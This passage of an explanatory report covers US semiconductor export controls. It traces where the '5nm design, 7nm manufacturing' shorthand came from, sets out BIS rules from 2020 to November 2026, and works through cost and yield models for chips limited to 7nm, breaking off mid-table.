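# Chip export controls and the 5nm design and 7nm manufacturing limits: the case for them and the evidence on China

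## What 5nm and 7nm mean, and where the two limits come from

Export controls on chips require companies to get a government licence before selling certain chips, chipmaking machines or design software abroad. Since 2020 the United States has used these controls to try to stop Chinese firms from designing and making chips beyond a certain technology node. A node is the industry's label for a generation of chipmaking, such as 7nm or 5nm (nm stands for nanometres, or billionths of a metre). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. In August 2022 BIS restricted one kind of design software, and commentators in China concluded that Washington meant to limit the country to 5nm in chip design and 7nm in chip manufacturing. BIS gave neither number as a limit, but the two are still a useful shorthand because they are close to the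 level Chinese firms had reached at the time.

### From a design to a working chip

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. The voltage on one part, the gate, controls whether current flows through another part, the channel. A logic chip is a piece of silicon with many transistors wired together to perform calculations. Qualcomm's Snapdragon 855, a phone processor of the 7nm generation, has around 6.7 billion transistors, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells, 2nd Gen 7nm*, a technical account of how the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes chips of that generation.

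AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Huawei's Ascend chips, are logic chips for training or running AI models. They do huge numbers of simple multiplications at once and stall if data arrive too slowly. Manufacturers therefore mount high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips, right beside the processor. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this pairing as the basic design of all advanced AI chips. It cites an estimate by Dylan Patel, head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. The 5nm and 7nm labels apply only to the processor.

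Many firms that sell advanced chips do not manufacture them. A designer such as Apple, or Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon, designs the circuit, and a foundry such as TSMC, or SMIC in mainland China, makes the chip. Designers use electronic design automation (EDA) software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022), the rule that prompted talk of two limits, describes the steps. An engineer starts with a model of how signals move between the chip's small storage cells. The software converts this model into logic circuits, places and wires them, tunes their power use and timing, and produces a drawing of the layout. The foundry uses that drawing to make photomasks, the stencils for printing the chip.

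Each foundry also supplies a process design kit that specifies its transistors, and the EDA software has to work with that kit. A layout made for TSMC cannot be manufactured at SMIC without changes. A designer who loses access to one foundry has to redo much of the physical design for the next.

Three companies dominate the market for this software. Wang, in *US ban on chip tech could hurt China*, cited figures from the market researcher TrendForce showing that the American firms Synopsys and Cadence together held 62% of the world market in 2022, with Siemens EDA third at 13%. TechNode, a site covering Chinese technology, cited a Chinese consultancy's estimate that foreign firms held 77% of the Chinese market in 2020. The news site Anue, summarising a later CSIS report, put the big three's share alone at about 80% in 2023, down from 90% six years earlier. By either estimate, most Chinese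 chip designers used tools that Washington could restrict.

### What the node number measures

In the heyday of Moore's Law, when transistors shrank at a regular pace, a node's number was the length of the transistor's gate, according to the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Around 2000, simple shrinking ran into physical problems. Engineers found other ways to pack in more transistors, and the industry kept lowering the number, so that 7nm transistors now have gates 15nm long. The magazine's *A Better Way to Measure Progress in Semiconductors* gives the earlier example of Intel's 22nm node of 2011, which had gates 26nm long and fins (a part of the transistor) 8nm wide. Paolo Gargini, an Intel veteran who chairs the industry's technology roadmap, told the magazine that the node number "had by then absolutely no meaning".

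TSMC's dimensions show the same thing. The first three columns below come from WikiChip Fuse. The last two, calculated from the first three, show how many times more transistors should fit in the same area than at 16nm. One uses the real distances, and the other treats the label as a length.

| TSMC node | Distance between gates | Distance between finest wires | Gain in density from the distances | Gain if the label were a length |
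|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16nm | 90nm | 64nm | 1 | 1 |
| 10nm | 66nm | 42nm | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 7nm | 57nm | 40nm | 2.5 | 5.2 |

Multiplying the two distances is a fair way to do this. Brian Cline, an engineer at the chip designer Arm, explains in *The Node Is Nonsense*, another version of the magazine's article, that the product is a good estimate of the smallest possible area for a transistor. TSMC increased density somewhat more than the distances alone suggest, because it also tightened the layout of its circuits. WikiChip Fuse lists the gain as 3.3-fold, which is still well short of 5.2.

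A better measure of a process is its transistor density, in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²), though this also varies within one node. WikiChip Fuse calculates 91.2 MTr/mm² for TSMC's compact 7nm circuits and about 65 for its faster ones. For 5nm, WikiChip gives a range of 130 to 230. According to the same site, Samsung's 5nm process has the same distance between gates as its 7nm process. Intel's 10nm is about as dense as TSMC's 7nm, or slightly denser.

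The 2020 edition of the roadmap that Gargini chairs went further, stating that the "5-nanometer generation" belongs to an 18nm node by the correct definition, as EDACafe (2020) reported.

The labels are still useful within one foundry's range, where a smaller number means a better process. TSMC's move from 16nm to 7nm, for example, gave either 35 to 40% more speed or 65% less power. But a government that wants to forbid "7nm" has to define it by some physical property.

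### Transistor shapes and ways of printing

In August 2022, BIS based its control on the shape of the transistor. In a FinFET, the channel stands up from the silicon like a fin and the gate wraps around three sides of it, so less current leaks than in the older flat design. Foundries have used FinFETs since their 16nm and 14nm generations, and TSMC and Samsung still use them in their 5nm processes. In a gate-all-around transistor, or GAAFET, the gate surrounds the channel completely, which gives tighter control of the current and makes further shrinking possible.

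BIS tied gate-all-around transistors (GAAFETs) to nodes of "3 nanometer and below", but chipmakers did not all switch to them at the same node. The South China Morning Post reported that Samsung began making 3nm chips with these transistors in June 2022. TSMC and Intel planned the change for 2nm, according to the trade report *US may ban export of GAA EDA to China* (2022). A ban on GAAFET design tools therefore covers Samsung's 3nm process but not TSMC's.

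Manufacturing has a different bottleneck, lithography, which prints patterns onto silicon with light. Advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193nm. On TSMC's 7nm process, one exposure with such a machine can print wires about 76nm apart. To get down to 40nm, TSMC uses double patterning, which builds up one layer in several steps. The fins, which are 30nm apart, need quadruple patterning. TSMC went no smaller than 40nm for the wires so that double patterning would be enough.

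Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5nm and can print finer lines in one exposure. TSMC and Samsung adopted EUV for 5nm.

This is the physical reason why 7nm looks like a ceiling for a country without EUV, though it is not a strict limit. TSMC began mass-producing 7nm chips with DUV in April 2018, even though The Wire China's *Semiconductor Shakeup* (2022) described EUV as necessary to make chips of 7nm and smaller at scale. According to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, EUV improves reliability, speed and volume, which lowers cost.

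ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that supplies complete EUV machines, and it has not sold them to China. Industry sources told CSIS that ASML was ready to ship, and that SMIC was planning to develop an EUV process with European laboratories. Then, in early 2020, Dutch ministers reportedly gave the Trump administration an informal promise to refuse the export licence. ASML kept selling DUV machines to China, including 81 in 2021, according to a Bloomberg report cited by DIGITIMES Asia (2022). In December 2025, Singapore Management University carried an assessment that still attributed the limits on Chinese progress to a lack of advanced lithography machines.

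### Where the two numbers come from

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the software control on 12 August 2022, along with controls on two semiconductor materials and a gas-turbine technology. In its press release, *Commerce Implements New Multilateral Controls* (2022), BIS justified the GAAFET control by citing the value of faster, more efficient and more radiation-tolerant chips in military and commercial uses, including satellites. The only node mentioned in the release or the rule is 3nm, and neither contains a 5nm limit on design or a 7nm limit on manufacturing.

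The measure's origin also makes it less likely that it was planned around China's position. The 42 member states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and on goods with both civil and military uses, had agreed on all four items the previous December. The new rules did not mention China by name, as Caixin's *U.S. Restrictions on Chip Software Exports Could Bite in the Long Term* (2022) noted, although many people assumed China was the target.

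The 5nm and 7nm figures appeared in Chinese commentary within days. The best-attributed version is in Asia Times, which quoted IT industry expert Hong Shibin from an interview with Beijing Business Today. Hong said the US wanted China "stopped at 5-nm in chip design and 7-nm in chip manufacturing" to slow its growth in high-speed computing and AI. Xinda Motor's *U.S. cuts off EDA supply, can domestic companies turn crisis into opportunity?*, posted on 15 August, has nearly the same sentence but credits it to "some industry observers". *How US Export Controls on Advanced EDA Tools Could Reshape China's Chip Industry*, on the Chinese developer site 21CTO, also gives no named source for the claim.

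These three judgements are probably not independent. Asia Times reports Hong as saying that a 5nm chip costs about $40 million to design with foreign EDA software and up to $7.7 billion without it. The Xinda Motor text gives the same two figures but attributes them to an unnamed manager at a Chinese design-software company. Both most likely come from one interview or article. None of the commentators cited a US document or official as the source of the two limits.

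The 5nm design limit seems to rest on the reasoning that if Chinese firms cannot get tools for 3nm and below, 5nm is the last major generation left to them. TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Semiconductor Industry Looking to Break Embargo* (2022) reasoned similarly, writing that the ban was equivalent to "setting an advanced threshold" for Chinese chips. But TrendForce also expected Chinese designers to move toward 4nm within two to four years, and the rule did not strictly stop them even at 3nm, since TSMC's 3nm process used FinFETs. The 5nm figure therefore slightly understates what the August rule allowed. The 7nm manufacturing limit comes from China's lack of EUV machines, not from the August rule, which controlled software and did not restrict manufacturing equipment.

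Rhodium Group's *Running Target*, published the month after the rule, inferred from official speeches and press leaks that the White House wanted to freeze China at 14nm, a generation SMIC could already make. The controls agreed with other countries applied at 5nm and below. In December 2020 the US had set a stricter licensing policy for SMIC on items "uniquely required" for making chips at 10nm and below. 7nm is more advanced than both the 14nm and 10nm thresholds, so China had reached it in spite of US policy. The 5nm and 7nm limits make more sense as a rough description of where Chinese firms stood in mid-2022 than as a target Washington had set.

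### Why the design limit is the more advanced one

A country can design chips it cannot make because designers and foundries can be separate companies. A design firm needs engineers, EDA software and a contract with a foundry, which can be abroad. In late 2018, according to CSIS, only Apple and Huawei were selling phones with 7nm processors. Each had designed its own chip, and TSMC had manufactured both. SMIC was selling 7nm chips by July 2022 at the latest, and its early ones were for mining cryptocurrency, which are easier to make than phone processors. Chinese design was therefore up to four years ahead of Chinese manufacturing at 7nm. TSMC had been producing 5nm chips since 2020, so a Chinese designer with access to its production lines could design for 5nm.

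The 5nm design limit matters separately from the 7nm manufacturing limit only for a firm that can still use a foreign foundry. Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, and a company in that position has little use for a 5nm design unless a domestic foundry can make it. The limit is then 7nm for both design and manufacturing.

Dependence on foreign software also constrains Chinese chip design, though this constraint is harder to tie to a specific node. Asia Times reported that Empyrean, the largest Chinese EDA company, said in its 2022 share prospectus that its software could support the design of some 5nm chips. TechNode (2025) wrote that even where Empyrean (under its Chinese name, Huada) and its rival Primarius claimed to support 7nm or 5nm, their tools covered only part of the design process. A designer needs tools for every step from circuit description to finished layout, so a few good 5nm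 tools are not enough to design a 5nm chip.

### What the limits would have to achieve

Hong explained the two limits by saying they would slow China in high-speed computing and AI. Later US policy had similar aims. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the export controls are mainly about AI and the computing power it needs, more than semiconductors as such. When BIS introduced much broader controls in October 2022, it also gave military reasons, saying they would restrict China's ability to produce advanced military systems and to speed up its military decision-making (quoted in Winston & Strawn's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China’s Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Industries*, 2022).

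Restricting process nodes is an indirect way to limit a country's AI computing power and military electronics. An older process fits fewer transistors into each square millimetre and uses more electricity for each calculation, so an accelerator made at 7nm should be worse than one made at 5nm or 3nm. But AI developers use thousands of chips together, and CSIS puts the training of GPT-4 at about 25,000 GPUs. A developer can in principle make up for weaker chips by using more of them, provided that somebody can manufacture that many and supply the HBM. It may also be able to get foreign chips. It is also unclear how much of a missile or a radar needs a 7nm chip. The question is therefore whether holding a country at 5nm in design and 7nm in manufacturing limits the AI computing power it can assemble and the electronics its armed forces can build.

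## What the export rules say about nodes

Since 2020, BIS has restricted items ranging from design software to finished chips, using different thresholds. The table lists the rules in order. An ECCN, or export control classification number, identifies an entry on the American list of controlled goods.

| Date | What BIS restricts | Where the line lies | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Sales to SMIC | Items "uniquely required" for chips at 10nm and below | SMIC's alleged ties to China's military industry |
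| August 2022 | Chip design software (ECCN 3D006) | Software for gate-all-around transistors | Military and satellite uses of faster, radiation-tolerant chips |
| October 2022 | Supplies for chip factories in China | Logic at 16/14nm or below, or with non-planar transistors; DRAM at 18nm half-pitch or less; NAND with 128 layers or more | Advanced weapons and military use of AI |
| January 2025 | Chips that foundries make for other firms | The same logic line, with a test of 30 billion transistors | Customers who misstate what their chips can do |
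| November 2026 | The same | The same line, with fewer ways round it for designers from certain countries | Oversight of firms that use foundries in third countries |

### SMIC, design software and factories

On 18 December 2020 the Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that suppliers may not sell to without a licence. Officials would normally refuse licences for anything "uniquely required" for making chips at 10nm or below, including EUV equipment, and would judge other applications case by case. The department cited China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian firms share technology with the armed forces, and what it called evidence of dealings between SMIC and the Chinese military industry. SMIC denied any military ties.

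The word "uniquely" weakened the rule. A DUV scanner or etching machine that can make 7nm chips can usually make 28nm chips too, so suppliers had to treat little besides EUV as unique to 10nm.

The software control of August 2022, ECCN 3D006, covers software "specially designed" for developing chips with any gate-all-around structure, if it takes a design all the way from circuit description to layout or tunes power and timing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) conceded that exporters would find "specially designed" hard to apply, since vendors sell EDA software in modules and the technical details may be trade secrets. It therefore delayed the control for 60 days, until 14 October, and asked the industry which features, such as automatic wiring or a type of simulator, are particularly suited to gate-all-around circuits. In September 2024 BIS extended its gate-all-around controls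 to the know-how for developing or producing these chips.

The rule of 7 October 2022 targeted chip factories. A supplier needs a licence for any item under American jurisdiction, including spare parts, if it knows the item will help make chips at a Chinese plant that operates beyond one of the thresholds. Two of the thresholds cover memory chips. The one for DRAM, a computer's working memory, uses half-pitch, which is half the distance between neighbouring lines in the array of memory cells. The one for NAND, the storage memory in phones and drives, uses the number of layers in the chip, which can be counted under a microscope. The Chinese memory maker YMTC had announced a 128-layer product in 2020, so BIS set the NAND threshold at a level China had already reached. SMIC's 14nm process had also already reached the threshold for logic chips.

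BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) restates the purpose of the rules as keeping China from surpassing the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. BIS argues that large AI models can help to design and use weapons of mass destruction, guide autonomous weapons, and improve military planning and logistics, and that these uses need chips with high processing power. It also worries that China would export AI tools for surveillance and for repression abroad. BIS does not tie any of these reasons to a particular node.

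### How the law defines a node

The regulation counts a logic chip as "advanced-node" if it has either a non-planar transistor architecture or a production node of 16/14nm or less. Non-planar transistors stand up from the silicon, and include FinFETs and gate-all-around transistors. In its October 2022 press summary, BIS combined the two conditions and referred to non-planar chips at 16/14nm or below, which is narrower than the legal text.

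The regulation defines "16/14nm" by referring to a table in the 2016 edition of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which Paolo Gargini chairs. The table lists the generations as 16/14, 11/10, 8/7, 6/5 and so on. A foundry could presumably dispute which row its process belongs in, but it would have a much harder time disputing the shape of its transistors, which is visible in a cross-section under an electron microscope.

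The shape test also covers processes with numbers above 16nm. Intel's 22nm process of 2011 had fins, so a chip made on it is an advanced-node chip under the current definition. A foundry that renamed its 14nm FinFET process "17nm" would still be covered.

BIS has converted labels into physical measures elsewhere too. In October 2020 it announced a control on technology for finishing silicon wafers "for 5 nm production", a rare mention of that number in the American rules. The legal entry specifies how flat the wafer must be, to within 20nm over a small rectangle of its surface, and doesn't mention 5nm. In December 2024 BIS replaced the 18nm half-pitch for DRAM with the area of a memory cell, the number of bits per square millimetre and the number of vertical connections through the chip.

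The rules start at the first FinFET generation, 16/14nm, although commentators were talking about 7nm. The official reasons would fit either threshold, but manufacturing explains the choice better. A factory equipped for 14nm FinFETs already owns much of what it needs to attempt 7nm, because 7nm does not strictly require EUV. A ban on 7nm equipment would have come too late once a Chinese plant had reached 7nm. The 16/14nm threshold was an attempt to stop the plant one stage earlier, although SMIC got past it anyway.

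There is also no clear physical boundary at 7nm. Transistors changed shape at 16/14nm and change again with the move to gate-all-around, but between those points mostly their spacing changes. BIS now has a control at each change in shape.

The politics had also shifted. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that the United States would abandon its "sliding scale" approach of trying to stay a couple of generations ahead and would seek as large a lead as possible. A fixed line suits that aim because it stays put while the rest of the industry advances. However, it also covers a wide range of chips. TSMC has sold FinFET chips since 2015, and many ordinary products now contain them.

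### The node inside the performance rule

In October 2022 BIS also restricted finished AI chips, under ECCN 3A090. This control looks at speed, and its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can theoretically perform. One such step is a multiplication followed by an addition, hence the factor of 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers involved. Manufacturers normally advertise operations per second with both halves of the step already counted, so in practice one multiplies the advertised figure by the bit length. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

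312 × 16 = 4,992 TPP

At 8 bits the A100 is twice as fast, and the result is again 4,992. Weighting by bit length stops a seller from making a chip look slower or faster by quoting a different number format.

The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres (a die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuit). The A100's die measures 826 mm²:

4,992 ÷ 826 ≈ 6.04

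Since October 2023, a data-centre chip has fallen under the strictest category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. The A100 meets both conditions. BIS says it made this revision after learning that chips not covered by the 2022 limits offered nearly comparable capability for training AI models.

The A100 needs a licence on TPP alone, since 4,992 is above 4,800. The density figure matters for smaller chips. Half an A100 would have a TPP of 2,496, well under 4,800, but it would also have half the area, so its density would still be 6.04 and it would still need a licence. A designer would have to shrink the chip to just under a third of an A100 to get its TPP below 1,600 and out of this category.

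A node enters the calculation in two places. The first is the definition of die area, which includes only dies with non-planar transistors. If planar dies counted, a designer could lower the density by adding cheap old silicon. Adding a 400 mm² planar die to the A100's package, for example, would reduce it to about 4.1. A chip made entirely of planar dies has zero area under this definition, so its density is undefined and only the 4,800 limit applies.

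A finer process also fits more arithmetic circuits into each square millimetre, so performance density tends to rise with each newer node. Nvidia's published specifications give the following figures for three generations of its data-centre chips, all made by TSMC.

| Chip | Process | TPP | Die area | Performance density | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 12nm | 2,000 | 815 mm² | 2.5 | 26 |
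| A100 (2020) | 7nm | 4,992 | 826 mm² | 6.0 | 66 |
| H100 (2022) | 5nm class | 15,824 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | 98 |

Performance density and transistor density both grew about 2.5 times from the V100 to the A100, so the node accounts for nearly all of that performance gain, at least arithmetically. It accounts for much less of the gain from the A100 to the H100. Transistor density grew by half, while performance density more than tripled because Nvidia also redesigned the arithmetic circuits and ran them faster.

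So the limit of 5.92 is just under what Nvidia achieved at 7nm in 2020. It is probably the closest thing to a 7nm line in the rules, but it applies to a particular style of chip, and good or bad design can move a chip across it in either direction. Nvidia's H20, which it made for the Chinese market, uses the same generation of silicon as the H100 with most of the computing power removed. Its TPP of 2,368 and performance density of about 2.9 kept it outside ECCN 3A090, and BIS had to impose a separate licence requirement on it in 2025.

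In January 2026 BIS loosened its policy for some of these chips and began to consider licences for China case by case. It again judges the chips by performance (TPP and memory bandwidth) and applies no node test. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) requires the seller to certify that the chip stays below the new ceiling, to say how many units it has shipped in the United States, and to show that the export will not delay American orders. These conditions suit an established American product much better than a chip a Chinese firm has designed for itself.

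### The foundry rule of January 2025

A foundry has difficulty applying a performance limit. The customer knows the chip's intended speed, but the foundry receives a layout and may struggle to work out the speed from it, even with full access. Some contracts also forbid the foundry to analyse the design.

In 2023 BIS told foundries to treat it as a warning sign if a product had more than 50 billion transistors and contained HBM. They were to assume that the product probably needed a licence, and investigate. BIS later listed problems with this test. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the performance limits. A customer could order a die just under the threshold and have another company package it into something more powerful. Chinese firms were also buying through intermediaries and shell companies, so foundries had little reason to trust what a chip's designer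 told them.

The January 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof. If a foundry makes a logic chip at 16/14nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, it must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and that the customer wants it for a data centre. BIS chose the node because it is "immediately verifiable by the foundry", while the foundry and the packaging company can establish the transistor count together. The rule applies to TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea because the United States also claims jurisdiction over foreign goods made with American technology, software or tools, and advanced chip production needs all three.

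There were three ways to overcome the presumption:

- *Route a:* BIS has approved the designer by name, or the designer counts as authorised. Authorised status was for firms from Taiwan and a group of mostly allied countries, without a Chinese parent.
- *Route b:* the foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- *Route c:* a packaging company on BIS's approved list does the same.

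BIS (2026) has since extended the deadline for applying to become an approved designer to 31 December 2026. Designers that apply after that date may count as authorised for only 180 days.

The transistor count is an estimate. The foundry multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adds up the dies in the package. At the density that WikiChip Fuse gives for TSMC's compact 7nm circuits, a chip reaches 30 billion at about 330 mm². At 16nm, where TSMC's density was 3.3 times lower, it would need nearly 1,100 mm². Lithography machines can usually print at most 858 mm² in one exposure, so a single 16nm die is always under the 30 billion limit. The estimate can also be well above the real number. For the A100 it is 75 billion, whereas Nvidia states 54 billion.

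A chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors can still need a licence for China. A 329 mm² piece of an A100 would be under that threshold, but it would have a TPP of almost 2,000 and a performance density of 6.04, which is over the limit for 3A090.a. The transistor count only determines whether the foundry must presume that a chip falls under 3A090.a. BIS also planned to raise the threshold for chips without HBM to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, presumably because phone and laptop processors keep gaining transistors.

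### What changed in November 2026

The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Most of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power in foreign data centres, but a shorter part amends the foundry rule. That part removes some of the ways to overcome the presumption when the designer comes from a country for which AI chips need a licence. BIS wants "critical oversight over companies headquartered in certain countries" that use advanced foundries in third countries. BIS's press release (2026) credits the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council and explains only the remote-access part.

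The clearest account of the change is 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in the Korean trade paper ETNews. Routes b and c are now closed to any designer that is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, one of the country groups that include China and Russia, or one of five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion: Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. These designers can now use only route a. According to 이, the change targets Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia, which could split an AI design into parts that each stay under the transistor limit and have them made in Taiwan or South Korea. But the firms that had mainly relied on these routes were small designers without approved status, so the change will also hit some that have nothing to do with AI.

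Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, agrees that the remaining options depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. The rule is in force, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise it.

Three designs by Chinese firms without BIS approval show what the amendment does. All three would go to a foundry outside China.

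| Design | October 2023 to January 2025 | January 2025 to November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3nm phone chip, 19 billion transistors | No warning sign | Passes by route b or c | Needs BIS approval or a licence |
| 7nm AI chip, 50 billion transistors | No warning sign | Needs BIS approval or a licence | Needs BIS approval or a licence |
| 28nm chip | Outside the test | Outside the test | Outside the test |

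The phone chip's position changes most. Before, it was well under the transistor limit even by BIS's generous way of counting, since a 3nm die of about 110 mm², at roughly 200 million transistors per square millimetre, has 22 billion. Now a Chinese designer cannot use that count, and the foundry has to presume that a phone processor is a data-centre AI chip until BIS says otherwise. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026) lists smartphone, television and car chips among those under threat.

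On paper, the November 2026 change made no difference to the AI chip, whose 50 billion transistors had put it over the limit since January 2025. Before then, the foundry had no prompt to check it, because the warning sign applied only to chips with more than 50 billion. Even so, exporting it without a licence was never legal, assuming it resembled the A100. Scaled in proportion, it would have a TPP of about 4,600, just under 4,800, but its performance density of 6.04 would be too high. In practice, the new rule may still matter for such chips if front companies were having them made in smaller pieces.

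The 28nm chip is planar at TSMC and most other foundries, so the presumption never applies to it. The performance limit still applies, and chips made on an old node can reach it. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, a 28nm AI chip, had a TPP of 736 on a die of at most 331 mm². Scaled up to the largest printable die, the same design would reach about 1,900, and three of those in one package would exceed 4,800. The product would be hot and clumsy, and a Chinese company building it abroad would also face the separate controls on HBM.

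### How far this matches 5nm and 7nm

The law on manufacturing is stricter than the supposed 7nm limit. Since October 2022, BIS has tried to cut off Chinese factories at 16/14nm, two major generations before 7nm. SMIC still makes 7nm chips, using the DUV machines and skills it already had and whatever it could still buy.

The supposed 5nm design limit was irrelevant to AI chips, which the rules restricted by performance. An A100-style design already exceeded the performance limit at 7nm, but a weaker accelerator could use a newer node. For other chips, the law allowed 3nm until November 2026. A Chinese company that was not on the Entity List could have TSMC make a 3nm phone processor, but from 2025 the processor had to have fewer than 30 billion transistors.

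Since 19 November 2026, the most advanced factory available to a Chinese chip designer that BIS has neither approved nor licensed has been a Chinese one. This is almost the reverse of the position commentators described in 2022. At a foreign foundry, the designer is limited to planar transistors, which The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) equates with mostly 28nm and 40nm. In China, it can use whatever SMIC can make, including 7nm.

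## Cost and performance models of a chip held at 7nm

The engineering case for a node threshold is that an AI developer limited to 7nm chips needs more of them, and more power, for the same training run. Both increases are fairly modest for a single generation, but they grow with each new node and with every manufacturing problem caused by working without EUV.

### One generation on paper

TSMC's *Logic*, a page on the company's research, gives the company's own figures for the step from 7nm to 5nm. About 1.84 times as many transistors fit into the same area of logic circuits, and the designer can make the chip 15% faster, cut its power use by 30%, or choose a smaller gain in both.

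Suppose one firm builds an accelerator at 7nm and another builds the same type at 5nm, with the same silicon area and clock speed. The 5nm chip has 1.84 times as many arithmetic circuits and uses 70% as much energy per operation as the 7nm chip. For the same training run, the firm at 7nm needs 1.84 times as many chips and 1 ÷ 0.70 = 1.43 times as much electricity.

Real chips usually gain less than this, because on-chip memory and the circuits for external connections shrink more slowly than logic. Between Nvidia's A100 and H100, transistor density rose by only 50%. But the gap widens as the rest of the industry moves to smaller nodes. *Defying Moore*, an article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, estimates that a 3nm circuit takes up about a third of the area it would at 7nm.

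### Printing one layer in several passes

A country without EUV also pays more to reach 7nm, because its factories have to print the finest lines in several passes, a technique called multi-patterning.

The simplest version is to print and etch every second line, then print and etch the rest in the gaps. This takes two masks, and the second has to line up with the first to within a few nanometres. If the second pattern lands 3nm too far left, the gap to the left of each of its lines becomes 3nm narrower, and neighbouring wires may short-circuit.

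Self-aligned patterning avoids some of that risk. The factory prints widely spaced ridges, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the ridges. It then removes the ridges. Two thin walls now stand where each ridge stood, so there are twice as many lines at half the spacing. Repeating the trick with the walls gives four lines for each original ridge. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart a Huawei phone processor and inferred that SMIC makes its transistor fins this way. It starts from a pattern with a spacing of 128nm and halves it twice:

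128nm → 64nm → 32nm

The walls line up with the ridges automatically, but a film that is slightly too thick or thin still leaves gaps of uneven width. The method also produces only long parallel lines, so the factory needs more masks to cut them into useful pieces, and those masks have to line up too.

Each pass takes time on expensive machines, since the factory has to deposit, etch, clean and inspect as well as print. Extra masks raise the cost per wafer most for chips with small production runs. In the cost model in SemiWiki's *Lithovision 2020* (2020), a 28nm wafer costs five times as much when 100 wafers share a set of masks as when 100,000 do. Each pass also adds another chance for a stray particle or a bad etch to ruin a circuit. If each pass left 0.01 fatal defects per square centimetre (an invented figure), twenty extra passes would add 0.2.

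TSMC's choices suggest that these costs are substantial. According to its *2020 Annual Report*, TSMC replaced some DUV layers with EUV in its 6nm process to improve yield and shorten production times. *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* (Cutress, 2019) reported that TSMC's 5nm process used EUV on more than ten layers and needed fewer total steps than 7nm, although it prints finer features. Ahmad and Wagner found that SMIC has since matched the density of TSMC's 6nm process without EUV, but with more complicated patterning and worse efficiency.

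### Die area and yield

Defects matter most for large dies, and AI accelerators use some of the largest dies in the industry. The simplest model of yield assumes that fatal defects land on the wafer at random:

Y = exp(−A·D)

Y is the share of dies that work, A is the area of a die, and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. A·D is therefore the average number of fatal defects per die, and the formula gives the probability that a die has none.

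Each of the two logic dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best accelerator of 2025, measures about 665 mm², or 6.65 cm². About 80 of them fit on a standard 300mm wafer. At 0.1 defects per cm², the yield is exp(−0.665), or 51%, which leaves 41 working dies. At 0.3 defects per cm², it is exp(−1.995), or 14%, which leaves 11. The table compares this with a die of 400 mm². Both defect rates are illustrative and were not measured at SMIC.

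| Die area | Dies per wafer | Working dies at 0.1 defects per cm² | Working dies at 0.3 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 665 mm² | 80 | 41 | 11 |
| 400 mm² | 143 | 96 | 43 |

Huawei has switched to smaller dies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, reports that the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two dies of about 400 mm² each, and thinks yield is the likely reason for the change. Many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. A wafer of small dies provides 2.4 times as much working silicon as a wafer of large ones at the higher defect rate, and 1.4 times as much at the lower rate. However, each chip made with the smaller dies has 40% less silicon to compute with.

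The same formula explains why a foundry can sell millions of phone processors and still struggle to make AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of the dies work for Huawei's Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² phone processor. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work.

The formula somewhat underestimates the yield of AI chips. Defects tend to cluster, so they spoil fewer dies than the same number scattered at random. Designers also include spare circuits and switch off the broken ones. Nvidia's A100 die has 128 compute blocks but is sold with 108 of them working, so a die with a defect in one block can still be sold.

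### The cost models

The best-known early version of the economic argument is *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020), by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They argued that older AI chips use so much energy that overall costs and delays are at least ten times greater than with state-of-the-art chips, making it "virtually impossible" to develop cutting-edge AI without the newest chips.

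A table from their model, which CSET reposted with a news article, gives estimated 2020 prices at TSMC:

| | 16/12nm | 10nm | 7nm | 5nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
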